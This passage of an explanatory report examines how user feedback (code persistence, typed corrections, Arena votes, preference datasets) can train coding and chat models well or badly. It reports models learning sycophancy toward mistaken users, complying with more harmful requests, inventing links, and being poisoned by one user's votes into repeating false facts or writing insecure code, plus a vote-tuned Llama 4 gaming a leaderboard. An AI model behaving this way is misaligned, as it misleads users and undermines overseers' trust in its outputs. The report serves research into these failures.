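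Judging a coding assistant only by how long its code lasts can make it look as good as a human programmer even when its code needs more bug fixes. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) found that across 182 projects, developers and agents changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as lines written by people, but agents' lines needed corrective changes at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

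In a later paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reran the designs of five studies on their own data and found that Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes depended on how commits were classified as bug fixes. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with those labels about as well as two people agree with each other. Measures of persistence are just as sensitive to method. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed code from the agent Devin sooner than human code, but only 3 did when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Anyone turning persistence into a reward has to make the same choices, and training will then amplify their effects.

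Other faults don't make any single edit fail. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. There were lasting increases of 30% in warnings from automatic code checkers and 41% in code complexity. The projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, and users could choose models from several companies, so the study doesn't measure the effect of Composer's live training. But it shows a kind of harm that an hour's feedback would miss, because each edit may be acceptable on its own and still leave the project harder to work on.

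### When a user's behavior is a correction

An outside test makes a user's reaction to an edit much more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 edits are correct and that users keep 95% of the correct ones whether or not they test the code. Users who only glance at the code keep 75% of the flawed edits, while those who run good tests keep 20%.

| | Users only glance | Users run good tests |
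|---|---|---|
| Kept edits that are flawed | 150 of 910 (16%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Rejected edits that are flawed | 50 of 90 (56%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Without tests, nearly half of the rejections are of correct code, perhaps because users prefer another style. A developer could give more weight to reactions that follow a test run, as long as the tests are thorough. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding a model for passing two simple tests taught it to write faulty programs that people were more likely to approve.

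When a user reacts soon after an edit, it is easier to tell what caused the reaction. If a program crashes a minute after an edit, the edit is the likely cause, but after a month of other changes it may not be. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work alone for hours, but also clearer, because users will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. But a rejection of the whole result won't show which of the agent's many decisions was wrong.

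The user must also have a stake in whether the edit is right. A programmer who will be woken at night when the service fails has a stronger reason to check an edit than someone writing a script to use once. But the error must cause the user more trouble than correcting it would, or the user will leave it in place, as the owner of the slow page did. Making edits easy to undo therefore improves the feedback as well as the product.

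These conditions vary from team to team. Xia and Miller found that for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of changes a project merged without review, its agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations, which makes sense for house style. But a team that rarely reviews code would reject few faulty edits, so a version trained on that team's behavior would get the least correction, even though it probably needs correction more than other versions do.

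## Corrections that users type into the conversation

When a programmer types "that's wrong, the function takes two arguments", Cursor can count the message as a dissatisfied follow-up. The programmer has also explained what is wrong and how to fix it, information that a thumbs-down or a deleted edit doesn't contain. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such messages, partly because they measure success differently, and few of them check whether the user was right.

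### Finding and sorting the feedback

Users don't label these messages as feedback, so a developer first has to find them among new questions and small talk. The usual method is to give a language model the whole conversation, along with definitions and examples, and have it list the messages that react to an earlier answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort these messages into five kinds, and Liu, Zhang and Choi do the same in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

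| Kind of message | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request | "By house, I mean apartments" | Whether the model misread the request or the request was unclear |
| Complaint with a correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | Whether the user is right |
| Complaint without a correction | "That is incorrect" | What is wrong, and whether the user is right |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | Whether the user suspects an error or wants more detail |
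| Praise | "Great, thanks" | Whether the answer was good or only welcome |

Two researchers on the 2025 study agreed well about which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini did much worse, finding only 36% of the feedback in conversations where people had labeled every message after the first. Of the messages it flagged, 39% were not feedback.

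In those conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, mostly complaints. This probably overstates how common feedback is, because about two thirds of the conversations came from an earlier collection in which annotators had already found feedback. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that, among nearly 89,000 ChatGPT conversations labeled by GPT-4, users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% and satisfaction in 5%.

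A complaint may also reflect a vague request more than a bad answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi scored prompts on seven criteria, such as how specific they were. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, prompts that led to complaints averaged 0.23, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. Someone who complains after a vague request may be clearly explaining what they wanted for the first time. This difference in scores did not appear in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats.

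Praise was an even worse guide. The Arena prompts that led to praise scored lowest (0.18), and many came from users trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praising it when it did. Training on that praise would reward compliance with harmful requests. The researchers therefore focused on complaints, few of which were about refusals.

### Why training on complaints gave mixed results

Liu, Zhang and Choi first tried training only on whether the feedback was positive or negative, using KTO, the method Williams and colleagues had used with simulated users. After this training, the small model Vicuna-7B scored about the same as before on one benchmark and worse on another.

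They then tried to use what the complaints said. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, wrote a new answer to each request. In one version it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the old answer and the user's complaint. Two small models then learned to imitate the new answers. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
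|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised to meet the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. Mistral scored 20 points lower on WildBench than it did with new answers to the same requests.

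The training method may explain this. The models learned to answer the original request with a response that met demands the user made only later. In the vegan pasta example, a model would learn to give a vegan recipe to anyone who asks for pasta. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes can make a model follow explicit instructions less closely, which would matter most on a benchmark full of explicit instructions.

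### Asking whether every user would want the change

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to remove such cases by having Google's Gemini 3 Flash check whether each complaint would apply to every user with the same question. A complaint passes if it identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety issue or missing crucial information, and fails if it concerns the user's own circumstances or taste, such as a wish for a shorter answer. This filter is among the most direct published attempts to separate corrections from personal preferences.

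A single message can contain both. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each message into separate points before sorting them. Their definitions start from the set of all fully valid answers to the original request:

- A point is a "Fix" if every valid answer satisfies it.
- It is a "Spec" if some valid answers satisfy it and others don't.
- It is "Null" if it conflicts with the request, is unrelated to it or gives no clear direction.

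"Make it shorter" is thus a Fix if the user originally set a 100-word limit, and a Spec otherwise. In a sample of real conversations, about 19% of the points were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Null. The share of Fixes is far below the 47.9% of complaints that passed the filter, partly because the sample included follow-ups that were not complaints.

Li and colleagues trained the model's default behavior only on Fixes. A second component learned from the Specs when an optional change suits the request, and otherwise leaves the answer alone. They compared this with a method from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, which trains on whole messages without sorting them. It computes a signal for each word or word piece in the model's old answer:

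signal = log(probability given the request and the follow-up / probability given the request alone)

Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the complaint shows that the extra words were unwanted, so the model gives them a lower probability when the complaint is in its context. A word whose probability drops from 40% to 10% in this way gets a signal of about −1.4. An unrelated follow-up, such as a sum to work out, barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

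In their own tests, Kleine Buening and colleagues got modest gains from 14,000 conversations selected for feedback. The model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with another model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. With unselected conversations the gains were smaller, and the model lost 0.6 points on hard math and coding prompts. When Li and colleagues ran the method on a different sample, it lowered both scores:

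| Training of Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 82.6% |
| Whole messages | 41.8% | 79.8% |
| Fixes only | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| Fixes and Specs, both as default behavior | 44.6% | 82.9% |
| Fixes as default, Specs applied selectively | 47.7% | 86.4% |

The result for whole messages is weak evidence against that method because a rival team ran the method on different data. The comparison between the third and fourth rows is more convincing because the model, the data and the team were the same. Adding optional wishes to the default behavior removed nearly all the benefit of the corrections on both tests.

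Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained a model on conversations with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, its answers suited this user better than the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons. This is useful in a personal assistant, but the method would also train a model to flatter a user who wanted flattery. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

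Sorting corrections by who would want the change does not show whether the user is right. Strictly, a false correction could not be a Fix under Li and colleagues' definitions, because no valid answer can satisfy it. But the language model that does the sorting has to judge which answers are valid without a source to check. If a user insists on the wrong number of arguments for an obscure function, the model may well classify the correction as one that matters to everyone, because it would matter to everyone if it were true.

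### Fixing errors with and without the user's help

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback is much more useful than earlier studies suggested. Without doing any training, they had models revise a faulty answer, with or without the user's complaint, and counted how often the revision fixed the problem.

In one experiment, the researchers took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming, math and logic, and had a model make four flawed versions of each. The model reversed a cause and its effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. One change turned a database command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. The model also wrote a short complaint like one a hurried user might type. In the other experiment, the researchers used 1,000 real complaints that had passed their filter.

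| Problem and model revising the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaint, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

(The paper's tables give slightly higher figures for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, 49.2% and 80.8%.) The complaints for the planted errors included the solution, but vaguer ones helped too. Telling the models only that their answer was wrong raised the success rate by about 10 points for Qwen3-8B and about 3 for Gemini.

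The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the two revisions. Developers often use an LLM judge this way to compare models. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge often chose the wrong one. For planted errors, it preferred the corrected revision in 54.6% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written it and in about 81% when Qwen3-8B had. For real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%.

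One reason is that a model that doesn't know what is wrong tends to improve the tone or layout, which the judge seems to reward. To get the benefits of both, the researchers tried polishing an answer and then correcting it, but the judge still preferred an answer revised twice without the complaint. Even when only the corrected answer had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34.2% of the time.

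A judge may also miss the same errors as the model it is judging. The researchers tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one revision fixed the planted error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on prompts where it could fix the error without help, but 72.2% of the time where it had needed the complaint. User corrections may therefore be most valuable for errors that an LLM judge is least able to recognize. A developer who uses such a judge to approve updates could reject one because of its real improvements.

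A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the judge was not shown the complaint. On Arena conversations, Liu, Zhang and Choi found that their reward model scored the answer written with the complaint above a fresh one only 19% of the time when given just the original request, but 48% of the time when also given the complaint. Showing the judge the complaint is an obvious remedy, but the judge may then reward an answer for giving in to a user who is wrong.

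### When the user is wrong

In the experiment with planted errors, the complaint was correct by design, so addressing it also corrected the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied real conversations, where a user's complaint can be wrong, and counted a revision as successful if it addressed the complaint. They describe this measure as only an approximation.

Suppose a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Only a revision that agrees counts as addressing the complaint, so if the judge prefers one that keeps Canberra, the experiment records an error by the judge. The filter should remove a mistake this obvious, and the model that graded the revisions was told to look for new errors, but neither safeguard is reliable when the subject is obscure.

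Almost by design, the measure also favors revisions made after the model has seen the complaint, because a model is more likely to meet a demand it has read. The rise from 70% to 89% is therefore evidence that Gemini did more of what users asked, but it doesn't measure how many of its answers became more accurate.

Human reviewers agreed well with the automatic grades for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). The formula for kappa is

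kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each approved 80% of revisions at random, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A kappa of 0.24 would then mean the graders actually agreed about 76% of the time, only eight points better than chance. The estimate is rough because it comes from 63 cases, and kappa tends to be low when most verdicts are the same. Even so, the measure is too uncertain to support precise claims about real conversations.

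The judge's apparent bias is uncertain for the same reason. If users were mistaken in 30 of 100 cases, a perfect judge would prefer the revision that followed the complaint in only 70, and the experiment would record the other 30 as errors. If the judge had no bias, users would have to be mistaken about two thirds of the time for the result to be 34%, which seems too often for complaints that had passed the filter. The judge also did badly on planted errors, where the complaint was right. So the bias is probably real, but its size in ordinary conversations is unknown.

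Users who are wrong may not realize it even when the model disagrees with them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to false claims in five languages. When models did push back, they tended to be indirect and to include some affirmation. An experiment with 300 people suggested that such ambiguous replies can leave misconceptions in place. Someone who reads a polite half-correction as agreement may answer "great, thanks", and the sorting model will classify this as praise.

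### Training on dissatisfaction

*DRIFT* takes a simpler approach, treating every reply that a user complained about as a bad example. Wang and colleagues pair it with a new answer from the model they are training, which sees the complaint and an instruction to improve. They then use direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The penalty for each pair is

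−log σ(beta × (rise in log-probability of the new answer − rise in log-probability of the old one))

where both rises are relative to a frozen reference model and σ is the S-shaped curve that KTO also uses. The model then writes new answers for another round, while the rejected replies stay the same.

After two rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, the benchmark on which training on revised answers had done badly. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after correction for the benchmark's bias toward long answers. Most of that rise came from a short warm-up on 491 cases in which a user complained and was then satisfied with a second answer.

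These gains are poor evidence that the complaints were right. Wang and colleagues tried a version in which the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint, and that version did nearly as well. The method also gave a similar gain on WildBench with data that contained no user complaints, only answers that GPT-4 had scored. The model may have learned mainly to avoid the style of the older ChatGPT models that wrote the rejected replies.

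The method has no safeguard for correct answers that users dislike. If a user rejects a correct diagnosis of a bug and the model rewrites its answer to agree, the false answer becomes the preferred one. The researchers found no increase in toxic language or in compliance with harmful requests, but neither test measures whether a model drops a correct answer under pressure from a user.

*WildReward* (2026) offers better evidence that typed feedback contains information about accuracy. Its reward models learned from users' follow-ups in real conversations, without human-labeled preference pairs. With 4 or 8 billion parameters, they outperformed some conventional reward models with 70 billion, and they did especially well on a test of correctness. The researchers think this is because people complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Meta's model of heart reactions, by contrast,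 was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Complaints seem to be right often enough to be useful on average, but any particular complaint may still be unsafe to train on.

### Checking a correction before training on it

A programmer's claim about how many arguments a function takes is easy to test. The developer can call the function with two arguments and with three, and see which call works. The developer may find that the user and the model are each right about a different version of the software. In that case the model should learn to ask which version the user has, or to mention both, rather than replace one number with the other.

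Code can also help apply a correction beyond the case that prompted it. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turned corrections on 299 questions into 24 small programs for deriving values from clinical trial data. On 1,201 other questions, the accuracy of these values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. When the corrections came from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned rules rather than just memorized answers. Because the corrections came from reference answers, the experiment did not test what happens when an expert is wrong. A developer can, however, run a program on cases with known answers before adopting it.

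When no program can test a factual claim, a judge can look for sources, as OpenAI's did in its tests of GPT-5.6. A developer could use the same check to decide which complaints should enter the training data. Since the user has already pointed to a possible error, the judge only has to find out whether the user is right.

Independent reports are useful when sources are missing or disagree. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, 20% of the people who receive it report the fault, and if it is right, 2% report a fault by mistake. A report from one randomly chosen recipient raises the chance that the answer is wrong to 53%, and a report from a second raises it to 92%.

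The second report adds this much evidence only if the two users' mistakes are independent. If both have read the same false article, one mistaken report might raise the chance of another to 15%, and two reports would then bring the probability to only 60%. Reports from people with different backgrounds are therefore stronger evidence, as Facebook found when it used complaints to identify low-quality accounts.

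Repeated reports from one account should count for very little. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user, using only prompts and votes, could make a model trained on feedback repeat invented facts to everyone. The user could also push it toward insecure code or plant false financial news.

Many complaints will fail all these checks because there is nothing to check them against. If a user says that their brother would never accept an apology by text message, no source can confirm it, and what other users say about their own brothers doesn't help. The model can still take the user's word and suggest a phone call, and the developer can leave the exchange out of the training data.

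## Finding out what a set of votes rewards before training on it

A typed complaint gives the developer a claim to check, but a vote between two answers doesn't, and nobody can investigate a million votes one by one. Before training a model on the votes, though, the developer can look for patterns across all of them, such as whether longer or more cheerful answers tend to win.

### Separating style from quality on LMArena

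The best-known public source of such votes is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies most reward models, but it scores whole models instead of single answers:

chance that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B)

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

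In 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site, tested whether length and formatting explained this. The group added four terms to the formula:

chance that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + *g*₁ × length + *g*₂ × lists + *g*₃ × headers + *g*₄ × bold)

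Each term is A's amount minus B's, divided by their total. A 20-token gap is therefore a difference of only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled the differences to make the four weights comparable. A single fit estimates both the strengths and the weights. This works because each model's answers vary in length, so the votes show how much better the same model does when its answer is the longer one.

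Length had a weight of 0.249, far more than the weights for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and A's answers are typically one rescaled unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.16, or a 54% win rate. If A's answers were two units longer, the correction would put B slightly ahead.

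With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. By October 2026 the site showed the style-controlled ranking by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. For example, LMSYS notes that an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and more accurate. It is also hard to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

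Some biases are easier to judge. Hardly anyone would defend preferring an answer because it is on the left side of the screen, for example. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary conversations. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left, as well as models from the same company as earlier answers in the conversation, and it added a term for each bias.

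Scores based on users' corrections can also mislead. The "steerability" score in Arena's newer ranking of AI agents originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September 2026 Arena began counting every turn it could judge, including those that needed no correction.

### The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted

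In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported an LMArena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta said the score came from an "experimental chat version". Developers could not download that version.

After questions from users, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version came 32nd when the site ranked it.

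Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized models and that Meta had labeled this one experimental. But Meta had not explained that the result did not apply to the model it was giving away. LMArena changed its policies in response, according to the statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks.

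That same month the site extended style control to emoji and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Emoji had almost no effect of their own, so voters may have liked the cheerful tone that often comes with them. The experimental Llama 4 dropped in the ranking once the formula included these features.

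The original style control missed tone because nobody had included it. A developer who checks only for known biases has the same problem, because the next model may win votes through a feature the developer didn't check.

### Finding features nobody listed in advance

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features. Their method has three steps.

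It starts by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ, but no person can read it. To make it readable, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to compress each difference and then rebuild it:

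features = the largest few entries of (*E* × difference)

rebuilt difference = *D* × features

*E* and *D* are tables of numbers that training adjusts to make the rebuilt differences as close as possible to the originals. The network has 32 features for each dataset but can use only about four per pair of answers. It therefore rebuilds the differences most accurately if each feature represents a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as emoji in one answer and none in the other. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when B does.

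Next, the researchers name the features. They show GPT-5 five pairs with high values of a feature and ask what distinguishes the answers. Another model uses only GPT-5's description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature if the labels match its values better than chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass this test.

The votes come in only at the last step, when a regression estimates how each feature affects them:

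chance of preferring A = σ(*a* + *b* × feature + *c* × difference in length)

The first two steps don't use votes, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to vote. In the PRISM dataset, 21 different models wrote the answers, which often differed in whether they engaged with a topic such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote several answers with deliberately different values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. If none of the answers refuses a request, collecting more votes won't show what people think of refusals.

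Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets. The table gives some of their results for five of the datasets, in percentage points of win rate after adjusting for length.

| Who judged the answers | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena voters | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena voters | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
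| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM participants | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment raters | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment raters | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit users | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Developers often mix such datasets, but some reward opposite behavior. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred answers that refused unethical requests, while LMArena voters penalized refusals more than anything else. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it with Anthropic's crowdworkers. A model trained on the mixture could learn either preference or something in between.

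The sustainability result shows why someone should read the examples behind a number. When the researchers looked at the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the votes, since three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically center or left. Voting against a digression is reasonable, but a reward model trained on those votes might mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

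The features don't fully explain the votes. Predictions based on them achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on the Anthropic data. The features are also only correlated with the votes, so voters may have been reacting to something else that tends to accompany a feature. That matters less for training, because a model can learn to produce a feature whether or not it was the reason for the votes.

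### Reversing votes against refusals

In the LMArena pairs with the highest values for refusal, one model typically declined a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. Most voters chose the unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result.

A reward model trained on the original votes was right on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%. After 1,000 votes were reversed, the score rose to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper's abstract reports as "+37%". Scores for other abilities, including math and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The improvement is large for so few changed votes, but the corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong,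 and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it.

The same reversals changed the ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to win about 66% of votes against a model that previously had the same score. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A developer who chose between models using the original ranking would have penalized some of them for proper refusals.

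Reversing a vote assumes that the refusal was right. The feature detects refusals, so a model that wrongly declines a harmless question about medication would also score high on it. The researchers checked examples with high values before intervening. A developer relabeling many more examples would need to check each request, perhaps with a second model, but Williams and colleagues found that such filters can miss subtler harm.

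### Predicting what training will teach

Finding a pattern in the votes only lets us predict how the next model will change, because training may not pick up the pattern. Bhalla and colleagues tested such predictions by training models and measuring how they changed. They worked mainly with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public dataset used to train the open Olmo models.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but applied them to the numbers that the language model computes internally as it processes an answer. They grouped features that tend to occur together and then searched the dataset in two ways:

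- Starting from a feature of the answers, such as refusing, they looked for the parts of the dataset where preferred answers had more or less of it than rejected ones.
- Starting from a kind of prompt, such as speculative physics questions, they looked for the features that distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones.

Both searches use the same kind of score:

score = average difference between preferred and rejected answers inside the group − the same average outside it

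Suppose only the preferred answer goes along with the user's theory in 40 of 100 pairs about speculative physics, and only the rejected answer does in 10. The average difference is (40 − 10)/100 = +0.30. If the average difference in the rest of the dataset is +0.05, the score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Subtracting the average for the rest of the dataset removes differences found throughout it, such as those that arise because preferred answers tend to be longer.

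The researchers then trained the model on Dolci's preference pairs and compared its answers before and after. Predictions that started from a feature accounted for 90% of the variation in how much features changed (an R² of 0.9), while those that started from a kind of prompt accounted for 58%. Starting from a kind of prompt is harder because many of the groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, often too little to change the model noticeably. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so the predictions might be less accurate for real users' prompts.

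One prediction was that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, because some of its preferred answers complied with unsafe requests. In tests, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did comply with more harmful requests after preference training. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, so a developer who tracked only total refusals could not have told whether the change was good.

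The search by prompt found narrower problems. Training made the model more likely to adopt users' framing of speculative physics theories instead of correcting it. It also taught the model to add links to answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of the links were invented.

General tests of sycophancy showed little of this. The model already scored high for sycophancy before it saw any preference pairs, and preference training changed the score only slightly. Such tests could easily miss sycophancy confined to physics. Cleaning the preference data could not have removed the sycophancy the model had learned earlier.

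### Keeping an unwanted lesson out of training

Bhalla and colleagues compared four remedies:

- Filtering removes examples that teach the unwanted trait, or just the words that express it.
- Reward correction subtracts a penalty for the trait from the reward.
- Steering adds the trait's internal pattern to the model's activations during training. The model then already displays the trait, so training has less reason to teach it. Developers switch the steering off afterward.
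- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the trait, such as "agree with the user's theory". An agreeable answer then looks like obedience to the instruction rather than a habit to use everywhere. The instruction is absent when people use the model.

Reward correction has the simplest formula:

new reward = old reward − λ × trait score

The optimal trained model's probabilities depend exponentially on the reward, so this subtraction divides out the trait's contribution to them. The size of λ determines whether that changes which answer is favored. Suppose an answer that flatters a physics theory has a reward of 0.9 and a sycophancy score of 0.8, while a correction has a reward of 0.7 and a score of 0.1. The flattering answer still scores higher when λ is 0.2 (0.74 to 0.68), but the correction scores higher when λ is 0.5 (0.65 to 0.50).

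The remedies worked well on traits that the researchers had planted themselves by rewriting 5% of the training data. One planted trait was a habit of bringing up goblins, which appeared in about half of the model's answers to one set of test prompts. Most remedies greatly reduced such traits, but removing individual words was less reliable for diffuse ones such as overconfidence. Results were more mixed for the traits that Dolci taught by itself:

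| Trait | Most successful remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too much formatting | Removing words, or reward correction | Formatting fell toward its earlier level, but targeting one kind, such as bold text, often reduced others too |
| Weaker safeguards | Reward correction | More refusals of harmful requests, mostly without more refusals of harmless ones |
| Invented links | Best of the four | A statistically reliable reduction |
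| Sycophancy about physics | Best of the four | A partial reduction that could be due to chance |

In the safeguards experiment, filtering could only keep training on the dataset from making the model more compliant, while a larger λ could strengthen refusals beyond what the data supported. Inoculation prompts gave no consistent benefit, so the researchers dropped them. Steering the preferred answers toward refusal made the trained model respond less to the refusal pattern. The researchers suspect the model learned to work around this steering, since the data was still training it to comply. Steering the rejected answers worked better.

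Sycophancy was thus among the hardest faults to remove. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to their formula, which treats traits as independent even though deferring to a false claim overlaps with politeness, helpfulness and justified agreement. Goblins are easier to remove because almost nothing useful depends on them. Raising λ to reduce sycophancy in general only returned it to its level before preference training, and very large values of λ made the model less accurate.

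### Patterns that an average hides

An analysis of average votes can overlook a preference that only a few users have. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to give harmful validation to 2% of users, a group too small to move an average much.

If the log records who cast each vote, a developer can measure how much voters disagree as well as what they prefer on average. Movva and colleagues did this with Community Alignment. Raters differed most on the feature for using paragraphs instead of lists. Its average weight was −0.37, so most raters preferred lists, but the weights had a standard deviation of 0.42 across raters, and the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The same calculation for a feature such as validation could reveal a minority that rewards it, if those people vote often enough.

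Neither method can tell whether an answer is true. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record correctness. A feature for agreement would therefore combine agreement with users who are right and with users who are wrong. A developer with an outside check on the user's claim could separate them:

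chance of preferring A = σ(*b* × agreement + *c* × agreement × user is wrong)

Here "agreement" is 1 if only answer A agrees with the user and −1 if only B does, and "user is wrong" is 1 or 0 according to the check. The reward for agreeing with a mistaken user is *b* + *c*. If *b* is 0.5 and *c* is −0.5, voters favor agreement only when it is correct. If *c* is zero instead, they choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time whether the user is right or wrong, which is preference pressure. The formula is easy to fit once the claims have been checked, but as with typed corrections, many claims have nothing to check them against.

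Companies would also have to adapt these methods to their own data. Both methods need two answers to the same prompt, so they are better suited to the side-by-side choices that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o than to its thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Most published results come from public datasets and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The loss of safeguards in a 70-billion-parameter model suggests that some of the patterns hold at larger sizes, but the experiments don't show how well anyone could predict the effect of a commercial update that combines several reward signals.

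### Deciding which preferences to keep
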